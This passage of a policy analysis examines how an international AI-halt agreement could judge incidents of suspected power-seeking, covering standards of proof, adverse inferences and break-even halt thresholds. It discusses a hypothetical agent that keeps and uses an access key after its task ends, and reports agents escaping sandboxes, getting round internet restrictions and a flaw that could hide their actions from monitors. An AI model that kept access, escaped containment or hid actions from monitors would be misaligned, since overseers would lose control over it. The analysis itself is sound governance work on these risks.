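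Britain gave the International Court of Justice (1949) three theories: that Albania had laid the mines, that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance, or that Albania had at least known about them. Britain offered almost no evidence for the first. Its witness for the second theory said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the court wanted more certainty for so grave a charge. The court never established who had laid the mines.

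The Court could still decide whether Albania had known. Since Albania alone controlled its coast, Britain could hardly obtain direct proof. The Court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines partly from its conduct. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired its coastal guns towards British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The Court also considered whether lookouts could have missed the minelaying, which would have taken at least two hours and left the nearest mine 500 metres from the shore. It sent experts to test this. On a moonless night, with experts from both sides present, people at one of the lookout posts could see and hear a small, blacked-out motor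 vessel. The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody.

Judge Zoričić thought this was guesswork. Albania had a new and inexperienced government, so its odd behaviour after the explosions might mean little. Nobody knew on which night the ships had laid the mines or what the weather had been. The lookouts could have seen the ships pass without realising they were laying mines. An AI laboratory's behaviour after an incident is open to the same doubt. If State A's engineers change every password overnight and tell nobody, they may be hiding an escape attempt or just embarrassed by a careless mistake.

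State A controls the laboratory's logs much as Albania controlled its coast. Under the Corfu approach, State B could build its case from the processor company's bills, its own server's records and State A's behaviour afterwards. State A could not simply reply that it did not know what had happened, because the Court held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and, up to a point, show how it used the means it had to investigate.

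The Court held, however, that Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines and did not shift the burden of proof. The inferences also had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Britain could therefore use more kinds of evidence, but the standard of proof stayed the same. In the hypothetical case, the server is in State B, so State A could ask for the same freedom to draw inferences about what happened there.

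The Corfu Channel case is a weaker precedent for inferring an AI agent's aim. Albanian officials knew what their lookouts had reported, but Britain could not get that information from across the border. State A may have every log and still not know why its agent kept the key. The judges could also rely on common experience of how coastguards behave, but nobody has comparable experience of AI agents.

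The judgment does not allow State B to break into the laboratory's network either. Britain had swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that a right to seize evidence by force would in practice belong to the most powerful states. But it still relied on what the sweep had found, and Albania's only remedy was a declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully. A government might willingly accept such a declaration in exchange for a rival laboratory's logs. The agreement should settle beforehand whether an adjudicator may use stolen records as evidence or only as leads.

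### Records the host state withholds

A court draws an adverse inference when it assumes that a document would have harmed the side that withheld it. State B would naturally ask for one if State A refused to hand over its agent's instructions, but the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to draw such inferences.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether British warships were spying on Albania's defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The court declined to hold this against Britain and judged the voyage by what the ships had done.

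Almost sixty years later, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to obtain the full text, and argued that Serbia should bear the burden of proof on some points because it had withheld the passages. The Court did not order the full text, observing that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the Yugoslav tribunal. It wrote only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it draw conclusions from the gaps. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that the Court should at least have allowed Bosnia "more liberal recourse to inference" because Serbia had withheld the documents, as quoted in Institute for the Research of Genocide Canada's *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution* (2010).

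The dissent is more persuasive on this point. Serbia's secret minutes might have shown what its leaders intended, and evidence about events in Bosnia was a poor substitute. The majority's reasoning would also help an uncooperative host state. The more State B learned from the processor company, the more easily State A could argue that nobody needed the laboratory's own files.

Drafters who want adverse inferences should therefore write them into the agreement. A workable rule would apply only if the technical body had asked for a specific record, State A could still produce it, and a hash or an earlier notice showed that it existed. State A should also have had a chance to show it to inspectors under protection. If it still refused, the adjudicator could assume that the record did not support State A's account.

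If a state withholds a record, the adjudicator should infer only what that record could have shown. For example, if State A withholds the agent's written permissions, the adjudicator may infer that they did not allow the disputed act, but not that the agent meant to escape. The IAEA's inability-to-verify rule is different because it lets the agency's Board act without inferring what the missing evidence contains.

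If State A wanted a worldwide halt, it could exploit an adverse inference by hiding a valid permission. The technical body should therefore look for evidence of permission elsewhere, for example by questioning the engineers who set the task, before it assumes that none exists.

### Who loses if the evidence settles nothing

International courts usually require whoever asserts a fact to prove it. State B asserts that the incident meets the trigger, so under that rule it would lose if the evidence were inconclusive. AI policy researchers disagree about whether the rule suits dangerous technology, and Scholefield and colleagues set out the two main positions.

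Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They concede that nobody can do this yet and suggest that regulators might instead assess more broadly whether the risks stay below set levels.

Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can act. He points out that a model that fails present tests of biology knowledge is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. His example of a test persuasive enough to justify a pause is a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make such a weapon.

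Both positions are about what a model might do in future, while a finding is about what an agent has already done. If they were applied to an incident, Righetti's assumption would put the burden of proof on State B, and Miotti and Wasil's would put it on State A.

Suppose both states accept that the agent used its key without permission after the task ended. The agent wrote nothing about why it did so, and reruns give mixed results. If State B has to prove that the agent sought power for its own sake, there is no finding, and there would be none after ten more incidents of the same kind. Requiring State A to prove an innocent aim would produce a finding, but State A would also lose after most harmless incidents, because nobody can show how the agent reached its decision. When motive can't be proved, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden of proof, which is a strong reason to leave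 aim out of the trigger.

Once the test leaves out aim, the two positions are easier to combine. State B or the technical body should prove the act. State A should then have to produce the permission, if there was one. State B could never prove that no permission existed anywhere in a rival's laboratory, whereas State A needs to find only one document. This rule asks more of State A than the Corfu Channel case asked of Albania, which had to explain itself but did not bear the burden of proof. The difference is justified because State A is not on trial and, unlike Albania, would have agreed to the rule beforehand.

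Righetti's randomised trial could also help with a disputed incident. The technical body could randomly assign its reruns to use either the original instructions or a version with clear limits, and have outside experts mark the results without knowing which version each agent received. The trial would measure how often that model oversteps a clear limit, though not why the agent acted as it did in the incident. That frequency matters more than the agent's reasons when deciding whether to keep training models like it.

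### The hypothetical case under each standard

Suppose the technical body has established the following. The rented processors ran the assigned research, and the copied files were research data. Both the laboratory's log and the server's records show that the agent's account used the access key to log in to State B's server four days after the task ended. State A has not produced the agent's written permissions, which it calls a trade secret. The agent left no record of its reasoning about the key.

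The table shows whether the evidence about the late login would meet each standard.

| Standard | The agent logged in | Nobody had allowed it | It aimed to keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Met | Met | Met |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| Balance of probabilities | Met | Met only with an adverse inference | Not met |
| Fully conclusive | Probably met | Not met | Not met |

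Under the weakest standard, State B wins even if the halt is triggered only when an AI aimed to gain or keep power. A login after the task is a recognised warning sign, and the claim of power-seeking remains credible even if there is a benign explanation. Laboratories worldwide would then have to stop training because of one unexplained login. If the standard were reasonable grounds, investigators would first have to test the benign explanation, because a scheduled program that nobody had switched off would explain the login about as well as a wish to keep power would.

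On the balance of probabilities, the outcome depends on the missing permission records. If the adjudicator draws no adverse inference from State A's silence, it has no document showing whether anyone gave permission, and State B loses if it bears the burden of proof. If the adjudicator draws the inference, State B wins, provided the trigger does not require the AI to have had an aim. Under the highest standard of proof, two matching records from rival states probably prove the login. But State A may have a genuine trade secret to protect, so its silence does not conclusively prove that nobody gave permission.

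If the trigger requires an aim, only the weakest standard clearly produces a finding, whereas three of the four standards can produce one if it does not. What must be proved therefore affects this case at least as much as the standard of proof.

State A could still end the case by producing a permission, sealed before the task began, that let the agent keep its access for a week. State B's complaint about the login would then fail under every standard of proof.

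## How the costs of a false halt and a missed trigger set the threshold

How probable power-seeking must be before a halt does more good than harm depends on how much harm a false halt or a missed trigger would cause. The phrases lawyers use for standards of proof do not specify that probability. Drafters can calculate a threshold in a few lines from rough estimates of the two harms, but rival states would arrive at different thresholds because the same mistake would harm them to different degrees.

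### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that an incident was power-seeking. *F* is the cost of a false halt, such as lost revenue and delayed medical research, and *M* is the cost of a missed trigger. Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same case, so *M* includes only the harm that a halt would have prevented.

A halt is a mistake only if the incident was benign, so ordering one has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Letting training continue is a mistake only if the agent really was seeking power, so it has an expected cost of *pM*. The adjudicator should order a halt when

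*pM > (1 − p)F*

which rearranges to

*p > F / (F + M)*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. If a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false halt, the threshold falls to 10%. Demanding 95% certainty would make sense only if a false halt were 19 times as bad as a missed trigger. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar figure on either mistake.

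O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, made the same comparison for a government deciding whether to accuse a treaty partner of cheating. He assigned the government a value for each of four outcomes, in which it accuses or does not accuse a partner that has cheated or complied. A government that gains little from the treaty and fears violations should accuse on weaker evidence than one that values the treaty highly.

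The formula assumes that a halt works. If the agent has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach, stopping new training prevents less harm, so *M* is smaller. With *F* = 10, cutting *M* from 50 to 25 raises the threshold from 17% to 29%.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

To estimate *p*, an adjudicator needs to know how common power-seeking is among reported incidents (the base rate) and how well the evidence separates it from benign behaviour (the likelihood ratio). The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent was seeking power, divided by the probability of seeing it if the incident was benign. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change the adjudicator's estimate.

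The two combine most simply as odds, meaning the probability that the incident is real divided by the probability that it isn't:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

This example uses invented figures. Laboratories report 200 incidents a year, of which two (1%) are real. The technical body tests each incident, and the test is positive for 90% of real cases and 5% of benign ones.

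| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Benign | 9.9 | 188.1 | 198 |
| Total | 11.7 | 188.3 | 200 |

The test catches nine in ten real cases, but about 10 of the roughly 12 incidents it flags each year are false alarms. A flagged incident is therefore real only about 15% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 gives the same result, since odds of 18 to 99 are a probability of about 15%.

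Suppose two states both put the cost of a missed trigger at 50, but a false halt would cost the first state 1 and the second 10. Their thresholds for voting to halt are then 1/51, or 2%, and 10/60, or 17%. If the test flags an incident and both states put the probability that it was power-seeking at 15%, the first votes for a halt and the second votes against it, even though neither has misread the evidence or acted in bad faith.

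The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 20% of the incidents were real, a flag from the same test would be right 82% of the time, and both states would vote for a halt. The base rate depends on the definition of power-seeking, because far more incidents involve an agent exceeding its permissions than a lasting drive towards power. Nobody knows the test's error rates either, because they lack agents to calibrate it on.

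Governments have neglected false alarms before. In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in their ability to verify a treaty if they would detect a violation at least 90% of the time. O'Neill objected that this rating left out false alarms. An agency could score perfectly by declaring a violation every time it looked, but the treaty would then collapse.

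An adjudicator deciding how much evidence to demand faces the same trade-off as nuclear inspectors setting an alarm threshold. O'Neill plotted correct accusations against false alarms in what he called an identification curve. The curve describes only the test, so its user must choose where on it to operate, based on how bad each kind of error would be and on their prior expectations. In the example, the state with *F* = 1 should vote for a halt on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 2, while the state with *F* = 10 should require a ratio of about 20, slightly more than the test's 18.

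### Adding another test

The technical body could run a second, different test on each flagged incident and recommend a halt only if both were positive. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. A second positive result then multiplies the odds by 18 again, which raises the probability from 15% to about 77%. But the two tests both catch a real case only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time.

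The table compares some rules the agreement could adopt. The cost columns add up the expected false halts and missed triggers in a year, with *M* = 50.

| Rule | Real cases caught | False halts a year | Share of halts that are justified | Yearly cost if *F* = 1 | Yearly cost if *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | None | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Halt on one positive test | 90% | 9.9 | 15% | 20 | 109 |
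| Halt if either of two tests is positive | 99% | 19.3 | 9% | 20 | 194 |
| Halt only if both tests are positive | 81% | 0.5 | 77% | 19 | 24 |

Requiring both tests is the best rule for both states. The state that loses little from a halt is almost indifferent among the three rules that ever stop training, and the other state loses 85 less a year than it would if training halted after a single positive result. The two states disagreed about how to respond to one flag, but they could agree on this rule before any incident happened. The single-test rule would hardly be workable, because if each of its dozen halts lasted a month, laboratories would be halted for almost the whole year.

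These gains depend on the two tests making their mistakes independently. If both relied on a transcript that the agent had falsified, the second would tend to repeat the first's error. Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of the benign incidents that the first wrongly flags, instead of 5% of them. There would then be about five false halts a year, and only 25% of the incidents that failed both tests would be real. An adjudicator who assumed independence would still believe the figure was 77%. If the two tests always gave the same answer, the second would add nothing and the figure would stay at 15%.

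The tests should therefore use different records and different methods. The processor company's bills and a rerun of the agent are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, whereas two AI analysts from one laboratory could easily misread the same log in the same way. O'Neill suggested supplementing a seismic network with a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the network indicated a nuclear explosion. Drilling would almost eliminate false alarms because it measures something quite different from a tremor.

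### Why alarms may become less believable as monitoring improves

O'Neill also compared two verification systems and showed that the better one can leave a government less sure what an alarm means. In his model, an inspector reads a signal of "guilty" or "innocent", and a treaty partner who knows how good the signal is decides whether to cheat.

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
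| Signals "guilty" after cheating | 30% | 76% |
| Signals "guilty" after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| How often the partner cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |

The improved system is more accurate in every way, but it deters so much cheating that an alarm is now as likely to be false as true. The inspector is still better off because there is less cheating. Wittman (1989) derived several similar paradoxes of information in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*.

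Better monitoring may not deter an AI agent as it would a government, but it can deter the laboratory that trains and contains the agent. Suppose stricter monitoring made laboratories so careful that only 0.2% of incidents were real power-seeking. The chance that a flag from the illustrative test was right would drop from 15% to about 3.5%. If every flag halted training, a larger share of halts would be false as laboratories became safer. The agreement should express its threshold as a probability and have the technical body revise the base rate every year.

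### The leading and the trailing state

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate. One round of new models could make that estimate out of date. But even a rough figure helps show why Washington and Beijing might put different values on *F*, although it doesn't settle whose would be higher.

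The leading state could lose its lead during a false halt. A halt on large training runs would not stop researchers from improving algorithms or training data, as Finke points out about caps on computing power. The trailing state could also copy the leader's methods from published papers, by hiring its engineers or by theft, while the leader would have nobody to copy. If the trailing state could catch up this way in seven months, a false halt of that length would erase the leader's advantage. The trailing state might then gain from the mistake. If so, its *F* would be negative, and it would want a halt whatever the evidence showed.

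However, a halt on training may still allow the use of existing models. The leading state's companies and armed forces could keep using better models than their rivals had, while the trailing state would lose its chance to train equally good ones. If that effect were stronger, the trailing state would have the higher *F*. Each government could sincerely believe that a halt favoured the other, as Washington and Beijing both seemed to when Amodei called for a slowdown.

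The length of the halt affects both states, because countries outside the agreement could use the time to build. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A two-week halt would give outsiders little chance to catch up, but a year-long halt might allow one to become a serious competitor.

*M* can also differ between states. If a power-seeking system threatened everyone's survival, each state would have much the same to lose. For lesser harms, the host state may expect to contain an agent that looks uncontrollable from abroad, because it can question the engineers and switch off the machines. In the hypothetical case, State B has found a foreign agent's files on its own server and has no such means of control. But the host state's confidence may be misplaced, and the most dangerous agent would probably first appear in the state with the most advanced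 laboratories.

### What each state would have reason to claim

No one can look up a government's *F* or *M*, so each state can misstate its own. If State B expects to gain from a halt, it can exaggerate the danger and call the evidence overwhelming. If State A has a lead to protect, it can describe the danger as remote and offer a benign reading of the incident that it doesn't believe. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, listed strategic misrepresentation among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race, along with poor intelligence and problems of interpretation and control.

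It is hard to tell from a vote which of these a state is doing. In the example, a state with *F* = 10 votes against a halt when it honestly believes the probability is 15%. It would vote the same way if it privately thought the probability was 90% and cared more about its lead than it admitted.

An adjudicator can use a likelihood ratio to judge how strongly an accusation supports a finding of power-seeking. Suppose State B would complain after 90% of power-seeking incidents but also after 60% of benign ones. Its complaint has a ratio of only 1.5, and would raise the probability that a flagged incident was power-seeking from 15% to 21%. The complaint should count for even less if State B might have provoked the incident. An admission by State A is much stronger evidence if admitting would hurt it. If State A would confess to 30% of power-seeking incidents and to 1% of benign ones, a confession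 has a ratio of 30 and raises the probability from 15% to 84%. Silence from State A would mean much less, since on these figures it also stays silent after most power-seeking incidents.

As with the choice of experts, the two states would find it easier to compromise before an incident. They could write a single threshold into the agreement, and the technical body could report a range for the likelihood ratio without knowing how each government intends to vote. Exaggerating the costs after an incident would then no longer help, though the incentive to lie about facts would remain.

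The two states could also share the cost of a false halt. If the state that loses 1 agreed to compensate the state that loses 10, so that each lost 5.5, both thresholds would become about 10%, and both states would vote for a halt at 15%. But compensation would be due only if investigators later established that the halt had been false, and they may never have the evidence to do so.

### Why states might halt on ambiguous evidence

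The calculation so far treats each incident separately, but laboratories and governments will adjust their behaviour after seeing how the adjudicator handles each case. If ambiguous incidents never lead to a halt, a laboratory has less reason to prevent them and may even prefer its records to be unclear.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a group can cooperate when its members cannot see one another's actions. Their example was a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not the others' output. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or only that customers are buying less.

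The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit now but makes one of these less profitable periods more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the period are set suitably, the added risk outweighs the extra profit and no firm cheats.

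Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they carry out the punishment anyway. If they excused a low price whenever they trusted one another, they could cheat safely and the trust would soon be misplaced. In Green and Porter's illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and the punishment lasts ten weeks, so an innocent cartel goes through about one punishment a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railway companies that fixed freight rates in the 1880s.

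Like the price war in Green and Porter's model, a worldwide halt falls on everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. A halt after an incident that was probably benign could similarly give every laboratory a continuing reason to control its agents. But it would be much harder to justify in public than a price war, because governments would have to stop a valuable industry over an incident that most experts thought harmless. The firms in the model have no way to single out a suspect, whereas a halt agreement can penalise a host state separately for hiding logs, so it can rely less on collective punishment.

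### Why too much punishment destroys cooperation

Punishing ambiguous signals imposes losses on careful states, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would gain 17 a year by relaxing its controls on agents, and that doing so would raise its yearly chance of causing a halt from 5% to 90%. To deter the state, a halt must make it lose at least 17/0.85 = 20. A state that keeps its controls then still loses 5% of 20, or 1 a year on average, to false halts. If the agreement is worth 3 a year to that state before those losses, it will stay in the agreement.

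If careful states faced a 20% chance of a false halt each year, the penalty for a halt would have to be about 24 to deter carelessness. A careful state would then lose almost 5 a year on average, more than the agreement is worth to it, so it would do better to leave. The same happens if the tests stay accurate but negotiators set the penalty far too high. With a penalty of 80 and a 5% chance of a false halt, a careful state would lose 4 a year on average, which is also more than the agreement is worth.

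A halt can leave a state worse off than it would be with no agreement, particularly if outsiders continue to train. In Green and Porter's cartel, the punishment is a return to ordinary competition, so even frequent false alarms cannot leave a firm worse off than if the cartel had never existed.

In a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce, an economist who helped to extend this theory, warned against punishing more often but more gently. He wrote that responding to a wider range of signals with a milder punishment generally wastes more, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. His argument concerns deterrence, so it does not rule out a provisional halt to contain an agent that may still be running.

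Ambitious agreements need heavier penalties because states gain more by breaking them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrated this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts the tariffs by 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. A halt on frontier training requires states to give up a great deal, so the temptation to cheat is strong and the penalties needed to deter it are heavy, which makes false alarms more damaging. One remedy is to require less of states. In Green and Porter's model, firms do best if they give up some of the available profit in normal times, so that shorter and rarer punishments are enough.

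Downs and colleagues thought governments had made a similar compromise in trade, setting penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to permit some when domestic pressure becomes severe. That leniency was designed to help politicians who expect to break the rules themselves, not to deal with unclear evidence. It would also be more dangerous in a halt agreement, where one deliberate violation could be a training run that nobody can undo.

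Every firm in the cartel also sees the same price, an advantage that rival states usually lack. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) examines what happens when each side sees something different. In the paper, "misperception" means an imperfect view of what a rival did, and "misunderstanding" means uncertainty about what the rival has seen. If State B mistakes a harmless login for an attack and retaliates, State A may see an unprovoked attack and retaliate in turn. A single misperception can start a long spiral of retaliation, and serious conflict can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions are very rare.

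Arms control has the same difficulty. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated rival states that try to influence each other by changing their arsenals rather than through formal talks. They included a bias in how the states perceive each other, and noted that a larger bias would make such bargaining almost impossible, while a smaller one would be historically naive. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, pointed out that states with different information about a violation will disagree about the right punishment, and that a formal procedure can give them a more accurate assessment and coordinate their response. This is a strong reason for a halt agreement's technical body to release its results to all parties at the same time, so that State A and State B each at least know what the other has been told.

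### When a missed trigger could be fatal

Some people would reject 50 as far too low a figure for *M*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. If a missed trigger could kill everyone, *M* is vast compared with almost any economic loss, and *F*/(*F* + *M*) is close to zero. A state that accepts this should vote for a halt on the slightest suspicion.

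In the example, a negative test result lowers the probability of power-seeking from 1% to about 0.1%. If *M* is more than about 940 times *F*, the threshold is below that probability, so the state should vote for a halt even after a negative result, and no feasible investigation could change its vote.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to stop frontier AI development and then use them without waiting for an incident. The halt could last decades, until developers have good reason to believe they can continue safely. This fits their estimate of the danger better than waiting would, since someone who thinks ordinary training is likely to kill everyone has little reason to let it continue until an agent misbehaves. They do not treat *F* as zero, because their comparison of strategies counts slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt.

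The main reply is that false halts also cause missed triggers. Governments that have stopped their laboratories several times for nothing may leave the agreement or ignore the next finding, and then nobody will stop a real case. Finke expects that powerful states with no hold over each other's chips would comply mainly to protect their reputations. After a series of false halts, a government could leave with little harm to its reputation.

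Including this risk changes the formula. Let *c* be the chance that a false halt ends the agreement, and *n* the number of later real cases that the agreement would otherwise have stopped. A false halt now costs *F* + *cnM*. As *M* grows without limit, the threshold no longer falls to zero but approaches

*cn / (1 + cn)*

If *c* is 20% and the agreement would have stopped one later case (*n* = 1), the threshold cannot fall below 17%, however terrible a missed trigger would be. A single flag that puts the probability at 15% would not justify a halt, but two independent positive tests that put it at 77% would. If the agreement would have stopped five later cases, the threshold could not fall below 50%. For human extinction, *n* cannot exceed 1 because extinction can happen only once.

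If each false halt carries the same 20% risk of ending the agreement, ten in a year would leave it about an 11% chance of surviving the year. Requiring two independent positive tests would raise that chance to about 90%. A government that most wants to avoid missing a real case therefore has good reason to prefer the two-test rule, even though it misses 19% of real cases and the single test misses 10%.

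Supporters of a very low threshold can answer that nobody knows *c*. No halt agreement has existed, let alone survived a false halt, and the 20% is a guess. If the true figure were 1%, the lower limit with one later case would be about 1%, and a single flag would be enough for anyone who thought *M* was enormous. A correct halt might also drive governments out, which would further weaken the case against a very low threshold. The dispute then depends on how much disruption governments would tolerate, which the parties can influence. If halts ended quickly once the evidence proved benign, each mistake would do less harm and the agreement would be less fragile, so the threshold could be lower.

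## What happens while a case is open and after the finding

Investigating a serious incident could take weeks or months, and a copy of the agent might be running all that time. A provisional halt would stop some training until the adjudicator decides. Because it is short, it does not need evidence as strong as a full halt does.

The costs in the earlier example give an idea of how much weaker. A state that put the cost of a false halt at 10 and of a missed trigger at 50 would vote against a halt if the probability of power-seeking was 15%. Suppose the 10 was for a year without training, and that cost is proportional to time. A thirty-day halt would then cost about 0.8. Even if it prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for supporting it would be 0.8/(0.8 + 5), or about 14%, so the same state would vote for it. The technical body could use the thirty days to run its second test.

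### What a provisional halt would stop

A provisional halt could cover one model, one laboratory or every large training run in the world. OpenAI has applied the narrowest version to itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to one model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

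A halt on one model disrupts little but is hard to check from abroad. State B would have to know which weights were running on State A's chips, and a laboratory could carry on with a lightly retrained copy under another name. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose stopping every training run above a set amount of computing, whoever conducts it. Inspectors can count chips and measure power use far more easily than they can identify a model. But such a halt also stops laboratories unconnected to the incident. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips with a built-in ceiling, or chips that need a licence to run, but they concede that this hardware is not ready.

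If the halt covers one laboratory, inspectors can confirm that its training clusters are off, and only the host state loses training time. But State B could then complain just to slow State A down, since its own training would continue.

A worldwide halt after every flagged incident would leave hardly any time for training, so a first positive test should stop only the training and use of the suspect model and its close relatives. Inspectors in the laboratory should check that both have stopped. The halt should widen to all large training runs if a second test is also positive, or if the behaviour seems to come from a training method that other laboratories also use.

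Drafters could also borrow a condition from the International Court of Justice, which can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before it rules. Waiting for the finding risks little if State A's agent has given up its processors and State B has cancelled the key. But if the copied files include the agent itself and somebody could restart it, waiting might allow harm that no later ruling could undo.

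### If nobody decides

A provisional halt needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. That rule determines which state gains from delay.

| Default | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| The halt lapses unless members renew it | The host state, which can withhold its logs until time runs out |
| The halt continues until somebody lifts it | The complaining state, which can keep inspectors away from its server |
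| The halt continues only while the host state owes evidence | Neither, if a dated list shows who owes what |

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the first two defaults. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency limits lapse unless the Executive Council approves them, while a pause that the technical body orders during a training run lasts until that body considers it safe to continue.

OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This is workable because it stops one activity, and the people judging the alert work for the company that the pause sets back. A state that loses nothing when a rival stops would be much slower to call an alert false.

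Under the third default, the technical body would ask each state for specific records and publish the date of each request. The halt on State A's laboratory would lapse on day 30 if State A had delivered everything, even if State B or the technical body had been slow. Otherwise, the halt would continue until State A delivered the missing records. Nobody would have to vote on who caused the delay. State A could still send the records late on day 30, so the technical body should have a fixed week to read last-minute records.

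### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence so far of how a laboratory stops and restarts. The table gives the main ones.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each workload |
| Announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
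| Largest planned run | That run alone | Until 28 August |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | 11 days |

These stops were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August, and OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it was not pausing all research or its products for customers. Anthropic's pause that summer was also partial. It said in a post on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

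OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. Twenty-three days later it had to stop again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's requirements had evidently not been strict enough, or it had not applied them everywhere.

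During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, resumed training on 1 October and told the public three weeks later.

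The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

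The pauses suggest that a laboratory can stop its most advanced training within days, sort its work into safer and riskier parts, and restart within weeks, so a thirty-day provisional halt looks technically feasible. They give little evidence about whether rivals would obey one, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI always meant to release Astra eventually, so the stop was partly an investment in the product.

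OpenAI also did not have to trust anyone else to stop. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). A company with that worry has good reason to keep its pause short. Under a halt agreement, State A might have to stop over an incident it considered harmless, for a period that State B had helped to set. State A would also want proof that State B's laboratories had stopped.

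### When training may start again

If the adjudicator finds that the trigger has not been met, training can restart the same day. After a finding of power-seeking, the parties need a condition for restarting, and Finke has compared several. He was considering a general limit on computing power rather than a halt set off by an incident, but one of his conditions, a period without AI-related incidents, would be an obvious choice for both. He rates it high on verifiability, medium on accuracy and low on precedent.

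Finke uses "verifiability" to mean that everyone can tell when the condition has been fulfilled and trusts the evidence. His high rating is defensible if the parties count only damage. Existing liability systems can measure damage, as he points out, and its size doesn't depend on the agent's motive.

It is much harder to defend if the condition is that no agent has sought power. Every incident in the period would need its own finding, and two states that could not classify one incident would be unlikely to agree that a whole year had been free of power-seeking. Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an incident is attributable to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. A database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors, so the total depends heavily on who decides which incidents to attribute to people.

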